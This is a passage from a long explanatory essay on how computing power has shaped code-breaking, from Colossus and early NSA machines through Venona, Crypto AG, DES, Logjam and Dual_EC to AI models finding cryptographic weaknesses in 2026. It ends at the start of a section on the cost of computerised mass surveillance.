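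The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, which made 1,271 combinations. In a message of 5,000 characters, a wrong combination gives about 2,500 agreements, usually within 35 either way, while the right one gives about 2,750 and stands out. In a message of 1,000 characters, the right combination gives about 550, and one or so of the wrong ones will probably match that by chance. The test therefore needed long messages, and testing each combination meant going through the whole message. For 5,000 characters, that is 6.4 million comparisons. A clerk making one comparison per second without a break would take 74 days to find the positions of only two of the twelve wheels.

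The first machine for the job ran two loops of paper tape side by side, and the tapes kept stretching and tearing. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, replaced one tape with electronic circuits that generated the wheel patterns. His Colossus started work in early 1944 at Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre, and read 5,000 characters a second. An improved version that arrived in June ran five tests at once, so it could try all 1,271 combinations in about four minutes. By the end of the war, ten of the machines were running and Bletchley Park had deciphered about 63 million characters of Lorenz messages.

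Code-breakers did some of this without Colossus. They had been reading some Lorenz messages by hand since 1942, when German operators still often reused settings, and they kept doing the last steps by hand. Colossus mattered most after the Germans became more careful, because the statistical test worked on a single message even if the operator had made no mistake.

### How far did this shorten the war?

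The best-known estimate is that code-breaking shortened the Second World War by at least two years and probably by four. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, gave this estimate in a 1993 lecture. He argued that without code-breaking the Allies would have lost many more ships to U-boats and taken longer to win in North Africa, and so could not have invaded France before 1946.

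The estimate assumes that everything else would have stayed the same. But the Soviet army would have kept fighting during those extra years, and the United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. Hinsley raised both points himself and said nobody could know what would have followed. His figure also covers all the code-breaking, including work by hand, so it doesn't measure what the machines added. Colossus had been running for only four months when the Allies landed in Normandy.

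Reading the enemy's messages doesn't always win the battle. The historian John Keegan pointed to Crete in May 1941, where the British commander knew beforehand of the German plan for an airborne attack and still lost the island. Germany also read Allied messages without anything like Colossus. The British and Americans were using a weak cipher to direct Atlantic convoys, and for much of 1942 and early 1943 German naval code-breakers read a large share of these messages, mainly with pencils and punched-card machines. Code-breaking clearly helped the Allies a great deal, especially in the Atlantic, but any figure for how many years it took off the war is a guess.

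### What the NSA's early machines did and cost

American code-breakers ended the Second World War with dozens of machines that each did one thing. Snyder (1977) explains in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* that these machines were expensive, and that the enemy had sometimes dropped a cipher before the machine for it was ready. A general-purpose computer would avoid this waste. In 1946 the navy sent a mathematician, James Pendergrass, to a series of lectures at the University of Pennsylvania, where engineers had just built the ENIAC computer to calculate artillery tables. He came back with a proposal that led to the navy's first computer, Atlas. The army began its own, called Abner.

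The code-breakers had their first success with an electronic computer before their own computers were ready. In July 1950 they ran a problem on a machine belonging to the National Bureau of Standards, according to Snyder's *Earliest Applications*. The army and navy code-breaking groups had merged in 1949 into an agency that became the NSA in 1952.

Samuel Snyder, who had helped to plan Abner, gives the costs below in his internal account, *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (1964), and his later article. The exception is Frostburg's cost, which comes from a short history by the NSA.

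| Project | Dates | Purpose | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1950–59 | Statistical attacks on ciphers | About $950,000 | Reliable, but could not handle large volumes of data |
| Abner | 1952 to about 1958 | Comparing streams of text | About $600,000 | Flexible, but often out of order |
| Nomad | Cancelled in 1954 | Sorting huge numbers of intercepted messages | About $3.25 million | Never finished |
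| Solo | 1958–63 | A desk-sized computer for analysts | $1,007,700 | One built, of 40 planned |
| Lightning | Began in 1957 | Circuits 1,000 times as fast | $25 million budget | No computer, but many patents |
| Harvest | 1962–76 | Searching and comparing large files | 32 percent over the estimate | Late and slower than planned, but used for 14 years |
| Frostburg | 1990s | Advanced mathematics | $25 million | 65 billion calculations a second |

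Abner shows how code-breaking differs from ordinary calculation. If you line up two English texts, about 6.7 percent of the letters match, compared with about 3.8 percent for random letters. When a sender uses the same key for two messages, those matches remain after encryption, so a code-breaker can recognize a shared key from a high count. Abner could make this comparison with a single instruction, nicknamed "Swish", which ran two streams of characters past each other, counted the matches and shifted one stream for the next comparison. Programmers liked it, but the memory needed careful temperature control, the printers and tape drives kept failing, and one expert quoted by Johnson called the machine "barely functional".

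Nomad failed for more ordinary reasons. By the mid-1950s, the agency was receiving 37 tons of intercepted messages every month and wanted a machine that could sort them. It signed a contract with Raytheon before settling the design. One of Raytheon's main experts on tape systems resigned, and its project manager failed to get full security clearance, so nobody could properly explain to him what some parts of the machine were for. Snyder partly blames the agency, which had not checked whether Raytheon could do the job and had too few technical staff to supervise the work.

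NSA turned down IBM's offer of an early version of Harvest for $3.5 million because its engineers doubted that the memory would work, and spent about $2 million on studies instead. Accounts of how well the finished computer worked disagree. Johnson reports that the people who ran it remembered it as "balky" and far below its specifications. Snyder wrote in 1977 that it had worked very well throughout and had done jobs that no other computer could. He may have remembered it too favorably. In 1964 he recorded that a 1957 review had expected Harvest to be between two and 200 times as fast as existing equipment on most jobs, but in 1977 he gave the range as 100 to 200. Still, NSA kept Harvest for 14 years, which it probably would not have done if the computer had been useless. Harvest's automatic tape library, which was about 100 times as fast as IBM's standard tape drives, met all its goals.

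Those orders also helped create the American computer industry. Former navy code-breaking engineers founded Engineering Research Associates in 1946 to build machines for their old unit, and the company's second Atlas design became a commercial computer, the Univac 1103. Solo became the Philco company's Transac S-1000, the first transistorised computer on the market. Even Nomad's design survived in an early Honeywell machine. Snyder wrote his article to win the code-breakers credit that secrecy had denied them, but he acknowledged that most computers after Lightning relied more on transistors and integrated circuits than on the techniques the project had paid for.

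The NSA's influence on the computer industry later faded, though it kept buying computers. Burke's *It Wasn't All Magic* quotes a retired senior officer who recalled that the agency drove the industry in the early days, kept pace in the 1960s and was struggling to keep up by the 1980s. The NSA says it had more than 100 computers covering five acres by 1968. It bought its first Cray supercomputer in 1976, and a later Cray, installed in 1983, ran at 420 million operations a second and may have been the most powerful computer in the world at the time.

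The number of ciphers the Crays broke is still secret. The NSA has twice released a history of its mathematical code-breaking from 1937 to 1987, but the newer version still has many passages blacked out, as Schneier (2025) notes in *The NSA’s “Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)”*. The declassified record is therefore good evidence of what the agency bought after about 1970, but poor evidence of what those purchases achieved.

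### Why most Soviet ciphers held

For a few years after the war, American and British code-breakers read a good deal of Soviet military traffic, but in 1948 they lost access to most of it. Johnson writes that on 25 August the Soviet general staff ordered many of its units to send encrypted messages only by landline. One radio link after another went silent, and when the links came back they used new ciphers and procedures. The Americans called this Black Friday, although 25 August was a Wednesday. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2003) dates the change to 29 October, which was a Friday.

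William Weisband, a Soviet agent inside the US Army's code-breaking organisation, very probably warned Moscow. Johnson thinks the Soviets may also have learned of the weaknesses in their own codes from captured German code-breakers. Faster computers could not help with messages the Soviets sent by wire, because American antennas could not pick them up.

The loss came just before the first Soviet atomic test and the Korean War. According to Salon (2013), alarm over these and other surprises led Washington to spend tens of millions of dollars on computer research in the hope of breaking the new codes. In 1956 a navy captain, Jack Holtwick, recommended a massive computer attack using a machine that would cost about five million dollars a year. Frank Rowlett, a veteran code-breaker who had moved to the CIA, thought the NSA's problem was that it relied too much on military staff and did not hire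 the right civilians. A government panel under William Baker was more pessimistic than either man and warned against any national strategy that depended on reading the highest-level Soviet codes. It advised keeping a team at work mainly to exploit occasional Soviet mistakes.

General Ralph Canine, the NSA's director, chose the agency's computers. At a party in July 1956, he is supposed to have said, "Build me a thousand megacycle machine! I'll get the money!" This led to Project Lightning, which President Eisenhower personally backed. The project produced 320 patent applications but no computer for breaking Soviet ciphers.

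The historian Matthew Aid has written that the agency got into some high-level Soviet systems in the late 1970s. If he is right, this came after a wait of about 30 years, and outsiders can't tell how much the new Crays contributed.

In the meantime, the NSA learned a lot about the Soviet Union by other methods. Soviet factories and ministries sent many teleprinter messages without encryption. Analysts found a missile range at Kapustin Yar, near Stalingrad, from unusual aircraft movements and later collected the weather forecasts sent there. They could not read one encrypted channel, but characters appeared on it around the time of missile firings, so an analyst could predict a launch by seeing whether the channel was busy.

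### Venona

The most famous success against Soviet ciphers began with a mistake by the people who printed the keys. Soviet spies turned each word into a number from a codebook, then added random digits, the key, from a printed pad. If they used each page only once, nobody could break the message by calculation. An intercepted group such as 9802 could stand for any number in the codebook, because some set of random digits would turn each of those numbers into 9802, and a computer could not determine which was right.

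But the Soviet printers made two copies of some pages, presumably under pressure from the German advance in 1941, and sent them to different offices. Suppose two spies used the same key, 5183, one to encipher the code number 4729 and the other to encipher 1350. Adding the key digit by digit, without carrying, gives 9802 and 6433. Subtracting the second from the first in the same way gives 3479, which is also the difference between 4729 and 1350. The subtraction removes the key, so the result depends only on the two original messages.

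In 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock of the US Army had his section put the beginnings and ends of about 5,000 Soviet messages onto punched cards to look for such pairs. That many messages form about 12.5 million possible pairs, so the search needed machines. His section found the first signs of reuse that October. The project came to be known as Venona, and the NSA later used Atlas on it.

People did most of the remaining work. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, rebuilt the Soviet codebooks entry by entry, and in December 1946 he read part of a message listing scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb. He had help from a Soviet cipher clerk who defected in 1945, papers the FBI had stolen from a Soviet trading company, and a half-burned codebook Finnish troops had seized in 1941. According to Johnson, each translation took about one person-year. The team continued until 1980, when it was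 working on messages that were 35 years old.

Venona led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, and helped expose Julius Rosenberg and the British diplomat Donald Maclean. Prosecutors never used it in court, and most of the evidence against the spies came from ordinary FBI work and confessions. All the readable messages about spies in the United States dated from 1946 or earlier. Computers could find where the Soviets had reused encryption keys, but they could not help with messages whose keys had been used only once.

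### Crypto AG

Intelligence agencies can also read a country's messages by selling it the cipher machine. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, supplied encryption equipment to more than 120 governments in the second half of the twentieth century. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported this in 2020, using the agencies' internal histories.

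The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had been cooperating with American code-breakers since the 1950s. The NSA helped design the ciphers for some models so that their output looked random but repeated often enough for the agency's experts and computers to find the pattern. The company sold secure versions to some customers and weak ones to others. Most of its staff did not know about this, and a few engineers who noticed problems met resistance when they tried to fix them.

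The agencies used the weakened machines to read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis of 1979, and the United States passed what it learned from Argentina's machines to Britain during the Falklands War of 1982. According to the CIA, about 40 percent of all the foreign messages that the NSA's code-breakers deciphered in the 1980s came from Crypto AG's equipment. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the secret ownership. The CIA had reason to boast in its own history, where it called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century", but it had no obvious reason to invent a story that would embarrass it if it came out.

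The purchase cost less than a quarter of Lightning's budget. But the Soviet Union and China, the two governments whose messages Washington most wanted to read, never bought the machines, so the trick did not work on them.

### When did calculation decide the outcome?

Machines were decisive when codebreakers had already cut the possibilities to a number that a machine could search but people could not. A guessed phrase cut Enigma's settings from 1.6 × 10^20 to about a million, and Tutte's test cut part of the Lorenz problem to 1,271 possibilities. Bletchley Park would have read far fewer messages with a thousandth of its computing power, and many of them too late to matter. Without guessed phrases, even a thousand times more computing power would not have let it try every Enigma setting within a human lifetime.

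A mistake, a theft or a deliberate weakness usually made the search small enough to be practical. The British could make their guesses because operators were careless, and sailors took a codebook from U-559. Soviet printers reused one-time pad pages, and Crypto AG's secret owners weakened its cipher machines before they left the factory. Tutte's statistical test is the best example of mathematics narrowing the search, but even he needed an operator's mistake to learn how the Lorenz machine worked.

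The Soviets obtained some of the most sensitive Western messages without breaking any cipher. Maclean, who ran the code room at the British embassy in Washington, gave them the text of messages between Churchill and Roosevelt.

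## Can a bigger computer break modern encryption?

Nobody can break a well-made modern cipher by building a bigger computer and trying every key. A bigger computer does help against some weaker encryption, especially when millions of people rely on the same number. In 2026 AI companies also used their computing power to look for flaws in the mathematics behind encryption.

### Trying every key

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, for its unclassified data, and banks soon used it too. Johnson's internal history records that the NSA wanted the designer, IBM, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56. That allows 2^56 keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected at the time that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day.

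In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a slower machine for less than 250,000 dollars. It tried about 9 × 10^10 keys a second, so a full search would take 7.2 × 10^16 ÷ 9 × 10^10 = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. On average, the right key turns up halfway through, but in a public contest that July the machine found it in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. The NSA could presumably have afforded such a machine many years earlier, so for part of the time DES was in use, an organization with a big budget could probably read messages that other people thought were safe.

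Longer keys ended that advantage. The table compares the EFF's machine with an imaginary one about 11 million times as fast.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 9 × 10^10 keys a second | Full search at 10^18 keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds | About a millionth of a second |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 430,000 years | 14 days |
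| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^20 years | 10^13 years |

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES in 2001, uses keys of at least 128 bits. At 10^18 guesses a second, the faster machine would need 10 trillion years to search them, more than 700 times the age of the universe. In 2025 the world's bitcoin-mining machines, which do nothing but make similar guesses, together made about 10^21 a second. At that speed the search would still take about 10 billion years.

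If the imaginary machine doubled its speed every seven months, as the largest AI data centres have recently done, after about 25 years it could search all the 128-bit keys in a year. But it would then be ten trillion times as fast as at the start, and no power grid could run it unless chips became vastly more efficient. Users can defend against it with far less extra computing by switching from 128-bit to 256-bit keys. This squares the number of possible keys but adds only about 40 percent more work, because AES scrambles data in 14 rounds instead of 10.

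A bigger computer alone cannot break long keys. A computer 100 million times as fast as another can search keys only 26 or 27 bits longer in the same time. This assumes that the key is random and that the attacker knows no shortcut.

### One huge calculation, many cheap ones

Large computers have a better chance of breaking public-key encryption, where attackers do have shortcuts. One common public-key method, Diffie–Hellman, lets two computers agree on a shared key while an eavesdropper listens. Both start from the same two public numbers, a prime and a base, such as 23 and 5. One computer secretly picks 6, works out 5^6, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other does the same with 15 and sends 19. The first then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the second raises 8 to the power of 15. Both divide by 23 and get the same remainder, 2, which is their shared key. The eavesdropper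 has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs to work backwards from 8 to 6. That is easy with a two-digit prime but extremely hard with a 300-digit one.

Software makers built in a few standard primes that millions of servers shared, because there seemed to be no reason to keep the primes secret or to make new ones for every server. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed why this was a mistake. The best method for working backwards has two stages. The first takes far longer, depends only on the prime, and produces something like a giant table of logarithms. The second uses the table to find the secret number behind one connection, and the attacker need only repeat this stage for any other connection that uses the same prime.

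The team tested this on 512-bit primes, which were left over from the 1990s, when American rules limited the strength of exported encryption. The first stage took about a week for each prime, and after that the team could find the key to a connection in about a minute. They also discovered a flaw, which they named Logjam, that let an attacker in the middle of a connection trick many servers into using these short primes. Eighty-two percent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, so a week's calculation exposed connections to about 7 percent of the million most popular secure websites.

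Most servers used 1,024-bit primes, which the team lacked the resources to attack, so they estimated how much computing an attack would take, in core-years. A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year.

| Length of prime | First stage, once per prime | Second stage, per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | About 10 core-years | 10 core-minutes |
| 768 bits | About 36,500 core-years | 2 core-days |
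| 1,024 bits | About 45 million core-years | 30 core-days |

The fastest machine on the TOP500 list in 2015, China's Tianhe-2, had 3.12 million cores and would have needed more than 14 years to complete the first stage for a 1,024-bit prime. The team thought that a machine built from specially designed chips, costing a few hundred million dollars, could complete that stage for about one prime a year. The NSA's budget was then more than ten billion dollars a year. Once the first stage had produced the table for a prime, 43,200 ordinary cores could decrypt a new connection that used it every minute.

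A table for one 1,024-bit prime would have let its owner eavesdrop on 18 percent of the million most popular secure websites. A table for a second prime would have exposed 66 percent of the servers for virtual private networks (VPNs), which companies and governments use to send private traffic over the public internet. It would also have exposed 26 percent of the servers using SSH, a tool for controlling computers remotely. These percentages count the servers that would have used the primes, whether or not anyone read their traffic. The estimates of the computing time needed may have been too high. When another team carried out the first stage for a 768-bit prime in 2016, the whole job took about 5,300 core-years, a seventh of what Adrian and colleagues had expected.

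The NSA may have built such a machine. Documents from Edward Snowden's files, which Der Spiegel published in December 2014, describe a system that picked up the opening messages of a VPN connection, sent them to high-performance computers and received the keys in return. Adrian and colleagues pointed out that an agency with the right tables would work in this way. But the documents don't explain how the computers found the keys. The NSA might instead have hacked the routers or exploited products that it had helped to weaken.

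Logjam is the best example from code-breaking of how computing can concentrate power. Only a rich state would pay for the first stage, but it could then read an enormous number of messages with little extra computation and without the senders noticing. The remedy was simple, though. Moving from a 1,024-bit prime to a 2,048-bit one makes the first stage about a billion times as hard. Browser makers began rejecting the shortest primes within months, and most websites moved to a version of Diffie–Hellman that uses points on an elliptic curve instead of powers of a number. No publicly known shortcut worked nearly as well against the curves.

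### Weakening encryption before people use it

The NSA also made some encryption easier to break by interfering with its design, as it had done with Crypto AG's machines. In September 2013 the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica used Snowden's files to describe Bullrun, the agency's programme for defeating the encryption that protects internet traffic. Bullrun combined code-breaking computers with hacking, pressure on companies and secret influence over technical standards. One Bullrun project cost about 250 million dollars a year, and its aims included making commercial products easier to exploit.

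The clearest known case is a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, and an attacker who can predict those numbers doesn't need to search for the keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards in the United States, approved the generator in 2006 with the NSA's encouragement. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and the standard did not properly explain where they came from. In 2007 two researchers at Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. Anyone with that number could see about 32 bytes of the generator's output and predict everything that followed.

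This attack would run on an ordinary computer. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

A hidden weakness can also help someone other than its creator. In 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that an intruder had changed one of the fixed points in the firewalls' random-number generator, which would have let the intruder read VPN traffic passing through them. The intruder needed access to Juniper's code but very little computing power.

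Snowden's files are a weak guide to how good the NSA is at mathematical code-breaking. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert who distrusts the agency, notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that they revealed a great deal about bulk access to unencrypted messages, hacking and backdoors, but very little about code-breaking. The agency may be better at it than the files suggest, because it may have found important shortcuts that no leaker has seen.

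### AI models start finding flaws

In July 2026 the search for mathematical shortcuts became much more automated. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not generally released, had worked out largely by itself. Finding each one cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models, less than the EFF spent on its DES machine.

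One attack was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK hides its private key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Several copies of Mythos read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One rejected the central idea too early, but another made it work, and they had a complete attack in about 60 hours. The researcher supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

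The attack cut the expected work of finding a key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions meant for real use are still impractical to attack, but their security, measured in bits, has fallen by roughly half. Doubling the key size would restore it but would sacrifice the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Experts missed the weakness in two rounds of review over two years, although the attack mostly combines tools that specialists already knew.

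The other attack was on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of ten. Cryptographers often study weakened ciphers like this to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos improved a known type of attack that saves time by storing intermediate results in a large table. It found a way to do the table lookups without guessing one value that has 256 possibilities. With this and other changes, the attack was 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best.

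This is a real advance, but it doesn't threaten anyone's messages. The attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. Even then, the attack works only on the weakened version.

The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack. It runs from start to finish on the smallest version of HAWK, so anyone can see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the AES attack. Mythos found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Anthropic expects the need for human checking to hold back this kind of research. That should matter less to a spy agency, which mostly wants attacks it can use and can check those by running them.

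The July attacks changed how computing power could help break encryption. Spending 100,000 dollars on a key-search machine gains only a few bits, but spending the same amount on an AI model may produce an idea that removes dozens. Anyone who learns such an idea can use it, so it doesn't stay scarce as a data centre does, but in July few people had access to a model good enough to find it.

On 30 November Anthropic published further work on the lattice mathematics behind two of the new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The company said it had found no practical attack but had become somewhat less confident in the mathematics' long-term security. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers thought the results were interesting but posed no threat to encryption in use.

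### The warning of December 2026

Two days later, the NSA told everyone who runs or supplies American national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Its new reason was that AI companies had privately reported discoveries that affected the security of some encryption already in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call to upgrade (Sabin and Olson, 2026, *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning*).

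On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a little more detail. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself, so they had always been there. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

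These statements establish that the weaknesses exist, since two competing companies and three parts of the government have put their names to them. They leave out nearly everything an outsider would need to judge how bad the weaknesses are:

- which algorithms they affect, and at what key lengths
- how much computing an attack would take
- whether anyone has carried one out against a key of the size people use
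- whether the NSA or a foreign agency already knew

Several experts have tried to explain what the warnings left out. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume the problem affects both elliptic curves and RSA, a widely used public-key method based on multiplying primes. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that there might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, a curve that much of the internet uses. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

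None of this is conclusive. The guidance directed operators to remove several kinds of encryption that the NSA does not currently approve for national security systems, and a method could be included without being newly broken. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also reports that the guidance suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. That would be odd advice if the agency knew how to break RSA at every key length with little computing power.

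Cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack on it takes clearly less work than the designers promised, even if nobody could finish the attack. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. A new attack that took 2^100 steps would break the curve in this sense, but a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key. At 2^80 steps it would need two weeks, and at 2^50 almost anyone could carry out the attack.

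The owner of the largest computers has an advantage only in attacks that take between about 2^58 and 2^85 steps. A good desktop doing 10^10 steps a second can finish any shorter attack within a year, and even the imaginary giant could not finish a longer one in that time. Steps on an elliptic curve are slower than simple guesses, so the real range is probably somewhat lower. Until someone publishes how many steps the new attacks take, outsiders cannot tell whether these weaknesses help a few attackers or many.

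### The reported pause

The idea that computing power might be decisive in breaking modern encryption comes from anonymous sources. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios, 6 December) that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, which tests some unreleased models, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. One fear was that China might steal the research.

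"Enough computing power" could mean that the companies need to run their models for longer to discover an attack, or that they already have an attack that takes a huge machine to carry out. In the first case, a single theft could wipe out the leader's advantage, because the thief would get the idea without having to repeat the search. In the second, the thief would still need the machine. The Axios report doesn't distinguish between the two. The companies also have some reason to talk up what their models can do, although these claims invited government controls that they may not want.

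*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) carried a similar Reuters story based on two anonymous sources. They said all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October, and Google's research reportedly came to a near standstill in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The Reuters sources said the agency was also considering requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limiting what customers can do with commercial models, and requiring that the NSA see any significant finding first.

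The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It described its role as protecting the companies from foreign spies while advancing research that helps national security. In the quoted parts of its statement, the agency does not say whether it asked for a pause.

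Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results. Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the same work: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited a warning by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

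A first look at new weaknesses in encryption would give the NSA unusual power, since the same agency protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It could use a weakness against other countries before their governments knew they needed to upgrade. But the public warning came within months of the discoveries, and VandeHei writes that it came sooner than even the companies had expected. That counts against the idea that the NSA wanted to keep the weaknesses to itself, at least once two private companies had found them. It doesn't show what the agency would have done if only it had known.

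### Recorded messages and the move to new encryption

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted message today and read it years later, after finding a way to break it. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. Its own rules, which the Guardian published in 2013, allowed it to keep encrypted messages for as long as code-breaking required. Recording is most useful against the public-key step at the start of a connection. An eavesdropper who has stored that exchange and later finds the secret numbers behind it can work out the shared key and read everything it protected. Digital signatures are less exposed, because a forger gains little by faking a signature after everyone has stopped trusting the old method.

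Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, turned this into a simple rule. Suppose messages must stay secret for x years, changing the encryption will take y years, and an attacker will have a working method in z years. If x + y is greater than z, some messages will be exposed while they still need to be secret. A foreign ministry that needs 25 years of secrecy and takes 5 years to upgrade is safe only if the attack is at least 30 years away. This was a worry long before 2026, because in 1994 Peter Shor published a method that would let a large enough quantum computer break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The new discoveries matter partly because they might make z smaller without any quantum computer.

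Post-quantum encryption limits the advantage because it relies on different mathematics. Once two computers switch to it, an attack on elliptic curves cannot decrypt their new messages, however much computing power the attacker has. The switch began before the warning, and in October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that post-quantum methods protected more than half of the traffic it handled from human users against this kind of recording.

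People have spent less time trying to break the new mathematics than the old, and Anthropic's work on lattices in November suggests that AI may find flaws there too. Many websites and browsers guard against this by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. NIST has also chosen a backup encryption method that does not use lattices. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that security specialists now care more about being able to replace an algorithm quickly than about trusting any single one.

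Organisations' deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant algorithms vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and to switch their most important systems earlier. Google's target is 2029. New equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Reports disagree about the deadline for the rest of the federal government. Matishak and Martin write that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 gives agencies until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Otto writes that the order moved the main deadline from 2035 to 2030.

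Some equipment cannot be upgraded. Many devices use an algorithm built into their hardware to check that their software is genuine, and the NSA warns that owners may have to replace these devices. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells encryption management tools, told Otto that the upgrade would be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organisations short of money and staff. Their messages will probably remain readable for longest to anyone who can exploit the old weaknesses. Upgrading also does not protect messages that eavesdroppers have already recorded.

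## Does more computing power make mass surveillance possible?

States have long been able to collect far more than their officials could read or hear. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and more than 100,000 informers to watch a country of 16 million, but could listen to only a small share of telephone calls. Computers later made messages much easier to collect and store, but for decades they did little to help anyone understand them. Segal, an NSA researcher, said in remarks that CompTIA reposted that the agency's data was growing "pretty dramatically" while the number of people looking at it stayed "pretty constant".

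AI models can now do much of the reading that surveillance requires. This matters most for bulk collection, the gathering of many people's communications or records without individual suspicion. But processing every phone call in a country takes less computing power than one might expect, and surveillance has often failed for reasons that more computing power would not have fixed.

### From a phone call to a list of suspects

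Collecting calls depends more on access than on computing power. A phone company can copy every call that passes through its exchanges, and a spy agency can fit an undersea cable with a splitter that sends some of the light down a second fibre. To get calls by either method, the agency needs a law, a willing partner or control of the territory.

Storage used to be expensive, but a state that records a million phone calls an hour can now fit a day's recordings on two large hard disks. Ordinary digital telephone sound takes 8,000 bytes a second, so a three-minute call takes up 1.44 megabytes. A day's 24 million calls come to about 35 terabytes (a terabyte is a million megabytes).

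A speech-recognition model then turns the sound into text. In 2025 Nvidia reported that its Parakeet model could transcribe more than 3,000 hours of English in an hour on one data-centre chip. A million three-minute calls contain 50,000 hours of sound, so 17 chips could transcribe them in about an hour at that speed. Crackling lines and local dialects would probably require a slower model, but a model ten times slower would still need only about 170 chips.

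Software then links each transcript to whatever else the state knows about the callers, such as where their phones were and who else they called. This is mostly database work. If everyone has 100 contacts and no contacts overlap, one suspect leads to 100 people, then to 10,000, then to a million. Until 2014, NSA analysts could follow American phone records through three such steps.

Finally, the software ranks people so that officials know whom to look at. It may only add up points for certain words or contacts, which any computer can do. Mistakes are the bigger problem. Suppose 500 people in a population of 5 million are planning violence, and the software correctly classifies 99 percent of the plotters and 99 percent of everyone else. It will flag 495 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people. Police who need evidence for a court would waste most of their time on that list, but a government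 willing to lock up everyone on it may not care about the mistakes.

### The price of reading a million calls an hour

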